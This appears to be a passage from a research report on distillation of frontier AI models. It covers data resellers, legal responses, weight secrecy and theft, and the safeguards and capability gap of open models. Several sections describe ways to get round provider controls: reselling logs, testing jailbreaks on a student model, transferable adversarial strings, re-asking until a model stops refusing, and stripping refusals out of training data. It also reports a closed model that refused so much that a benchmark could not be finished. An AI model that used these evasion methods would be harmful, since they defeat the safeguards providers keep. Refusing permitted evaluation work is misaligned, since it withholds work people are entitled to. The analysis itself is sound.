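A copier can avoid most of these controls by never contacting the provider. A reseller that passes customers' requests through its own accounts can record the prompts and replies, then sell the records to a developer. The provider has no developer account to close, and because the requests came from ordinary users, they don't have the repetitive form that exposed other campaigns.

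Purchased logs have disadvantages as training data. The buyer can't choose the prompts, and Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggest that choosing them well matters. The logs would also contain mostly ordinary answers and summaries, because moving encrypted reasoning between accounts no longer works on several Claude models. A buyer could still use a method such as Trace Inversion to write new reasoning for those answers.

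Acting against resellers would stop them from collecting logs, and closing their accounts faster would reduce how much they can record. But a business with a legitimate product built on Claude also keeps its customers' conversations, and a provider would find it hard to tell from the requests alone whether that business later sold them.

### Legal responses

Providers' contracts contain the clearest rules against copying a model through its outputs. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, but it has less recourse against someone who bought the model's output from a reseller and never accepted the terms, or a company in another country that used a false name.

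Reuters describes distillation itself as legal. US officials argue that some large-scale campaigns amount to intellectual property theft, but whether they do depends on more than the training method. Using false identities, evading access controls and breaching contracts may each have legal consequences, however a court rules on who owns a model's answers.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he told them mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to avoid detection and extract capabilities from US models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the administration planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and explore ways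 to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum directs government policy and doesn't give private companies a basis for suing copiers.

In the same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283, a bill on extracting American AI models. The committee's approval created no new offence or penalty, because both chambers of Congress must pass a bill before it can become law.

Sanctions would have more immediate effect on a company that buys US technology or does business in dollars. On 23 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" when covert distillation crosses the line into theft of intellectual property. He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements such as Bessent's and announced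 no sanctions. The day before, the US government had said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. That would limit the computing power a company has for training on copied text but wouldn't stop it from collecting the text.

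## What private weights prevent and what they do not

A company that sells access to a model gives customers some of what the model computes but keeps the weights private. How well this protects the model depends on which outputs the company sells and whether anyone steals the weights.

### Four levels of access

The table compares customers who receive text, log-probabilities or embeddings with someone who holds the full weights.

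| Access | What someone can reproduce | What they must still pay for | What the provider can monitor or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The teacher's style and some of its skill in the subjects queried | Queries, a good base model, computing power for training | Every query. It can alter answers, hide reasoning and close accounts |
| Text with log-probabilities | The same, from less text. With enough scores, also the last layer's width and its matrix up to an unknown factor | The same, plus extra calls to reconstruct full sets of scores | The same. It can also stop returning log-probabilities |
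| Embeddings | Similar vectors, with larger errors on unfamiliar subjects | A query for each input, a base encoder, computing power for training | Every query. It can add noise and close accounts |
| Full weights | The whole model, exactly | Computing power to run it | Nothing |

A copier often gets the base model free, because companies such as Alibaba publish strong ones. It is harder to avoid paying for the teacher's outputs and the computing power for training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's abilities depend partly on how much of each the copier can obtain.

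### What secrecy prevents

Someone with access to the weights can make an exact copy by transferring a file. A model with 65 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 130 gigabytes, which could be transferred in about 17 minutes at one gigabit per second. Someone who has only the model's outputs must spend much longer collecting data and training, and ends up with a different model that may fail where the original doesn't.

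Keeping the weights private also stops outsiders from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but people with access to the weights can often easily reverse this training, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they run the training on their own servers and can inspect the data first.

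A provider can also use safeguards that are separate from the model, such as screening requests with classifiers, watching for misuse and banning customers, but these work only while it controls access. Someone running the weights on a private machine is limited only by computing power, which can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a cyberattack test using 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5.

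A customer who receives only text sees none of the model's internal features. Someone with the weights can read the features at every layer and train a student on them, as FitNets does. They can also compute gradients, which make it much easier to find inputs that cause the model to misbehave.

### Theft of the weights

All these protections disappear if someone steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, was an early systematic account of how a developer could prevent such theft. It calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they combine the developer's investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

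The report identifies 38 attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates which attacks are feasible for each kind of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels with a preliminary benchmark for each.

Stealing the weights bypasses almost all defences against distillation, because they work between the model and the customer. A thief can read the full reasoning trace and has no account for the provider to limit or close. Antidistillation sampling and most watermarks change how the provider's software picks tokens, and the thief would use different software. A defence built into the weights would survive the theft, but someone who already has the original model has little need to train a student. A thief who wanted a smaller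 model could distil one using all of the original's probabilities and features.

Even strong security for the weights does not prevent distillation. According to OpenAI, the operators behind the July 2026 campaign against its hidden reasoning did not compromise a database.

A rival could also benefit from stealing a developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

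Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways these methods could leak, including casual remarks and conference talks. Much of the protection at their lower levels of security is already common in the industry. The highest levels would require measures such as isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, possibly with government help. A rival who learned a method would still have to train a model, but could build a better base model, which would probably also gain more from distillation.

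### Answers already delivered and attacks prepared offline

A provider can close a copier's account but can't recall the answers it has already sent. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that distilling DeepSeek's R1 needed around 4 billion. If both estimates are right, MiniMax could have kept 25 times the amount needed for R1 even after Anthropic closed every account.

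Answers already collected from a model become less useful as better models to copy appear, but a copier can train on them again whenever a stronger base model comes out. The stronger base may gain more from the same answers, as it did in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments. New defences can only limit what copiers collect from now on, so their effect on finished copies may take a generation or more to show.

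Keeping the weights private also doesn't stop reconnaissance, in which a copier uses a student to study the teacher's weaknesses. The copier might try 100,000 prompts on the student and send only the 50 most successful to the teacher, which would leave the provider far fewer suspicious requests to notice.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models, including Vicuna, to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, though they worked much more often on OpenAI's than on Anthropic's. Zou and colleagues suggested the difference might be because Vicuna had trained on ChatGPT's answers, but Anthropic's safeguards may also have been stronger.

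An attacker would still have to test each weakness found in the student on the real service, because a student can be about as accurate as its teacher but make different mistakes, as Xu and colleagues' graph model did.

### Safeguards in models alleged to be copies

Like Anthropic, OpenAI warns that a student can learn a teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. In its example, a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may learn skills that also help with attacks. The teacher could refuse every harmful request and still pass on those skills.

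Government testers have examined several models from developers accused of copying. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June 2026. It judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. The model also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with.

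However, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent better than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had evaluated. CAISI adds that anyone who runs the model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its test, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. The two assessments are compatible, because a model may decline very few requests but still resist attempts to trick it into answering those.

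DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of 41 targets in a joint test by US and UK institutes. The most capable closed models averaged 20 targets with their safeguards off. The K3 result measures capability and is little evidence of what the model would refuse to do.

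The next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Tribune, citing Anthropic, reports that US government testers judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and able to build complete exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a later test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

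Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters say the safeguards included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave out the rest.

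These evaluations don't show that distillation weakened the safeguards. Every open-weight model loses the protection of account bans and compulsory monitoring, even if its developer didn't copy another model. Developers also choose how much refusal training to do. A student trained on a teacher's refusals may learn to refuse too, but a copier who wants a more compliant model can delete the refusals from the training data.

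It is also uncertain how much copying contributed to these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so GPT-5.5 could have contributed only to the later part of GLM-5.2's training.

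Researchers could test whether distillation weakens safeguards by training several students from the same base model, some with the teacher's outputs and some without, and giving half of each group the same refusal training. If the distilled students still refused fewer harmful requests than the undistilled ones after that training, distillation would be a likely cause. None of the evaluations above made this comparison.

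### The time gap between closed and open models

People often cite the short delay between the best closed models and similar open ones as a sign of how much copying helps. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

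The scores are imprecise. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158.2).

AISI found a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it had fewer of these simulations.

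AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's later estimate, published in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has grown.

Both estimates depend on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting the open models may run them poorly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement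 over its release.

Even a perfect measurement of how far open models lag wouldn't show how much copying had helped them catch up. If they are four months behind, they might have been nine months behind without copying, or still four. Developers can also catch up by working out how a rival achieved something. The Epoch essay mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

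Computing power matters too. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The essay's tentative estimate, based on a few uneven examples, is that distillation may let a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distilling R1 seemed to save several times the pre-training on one benchmark and hundreds of times or more on another.

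In coding, open models may stay close for reasons other than copying. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points to the large amount of public code and to how well programming suits reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether a program works. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. That training could have included both reinforcement learning and another model's answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

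Even a model's developer may find it hard to trace a teacher's contribution. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make training data for a small model that converts PDFs into text. The small model then produces a much larger dataset for training other models. Those models depend partly on GPT but may never have trained on a sentence that GPT wrote.

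The measured gap also depends on which companies publish their weights. Alibaba is one of the companies the US agencies accuse of copying, but its Qwen3-Max is available only through an API and so counts as closed. If Alibaba published the model's weights, the gap could shrink without any change in how much anyone had copied.

The new defences may provide a better test. If extraction has fallen by 90% or more, and copying was the main reason open models kept up, the gap should widen as developers use up their old data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that ending extraction campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. New limits on chip exports would complicate the test because they could also widen the gap.

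### When the weights are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the interface defences. They can't hide the reasoning trace, limit queries or withdraw the model once people have copies. But users can run the model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights.

Many of these developers allow or even encourage distillation. DeepSeek published its own distilled versions of R1, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3, according to CNAS. A student of an open teacher is still limited by its own size. The Epoch essay gives these scores, in per cent, for Qwen students trained on R1's output:

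| Student's parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student got most of the largest one's score on MATH but less than half of its score on AIME, which has harder problems. Free access to the teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a small model with the same abilities.

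A developer can restrict distillation in a model's licence. GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, while Epoch lists other models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, as restricted. But a licence is hard to enforce when the developer can't see who is using the model. Users can leave out an ordinary watermark, so the developer would have to train one into the weights, and fine-tuning might still remove it.

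The other option is to make the model a poor teacher, as DOGe tries to do by retraining the final layer. This seems less promising when the weights are public, because a copier could train a student on features from earlier layers, or retrain the final layer on ordinary text before using the model as a teacher.

Some companies fine-tune a public model and keep only the fine-tuned version private. A copier can download the same public model, which would save much of the work of building a student. The student would also have the same starting weights as the private model, and subliminal learning is strongest when two models share starting weights.
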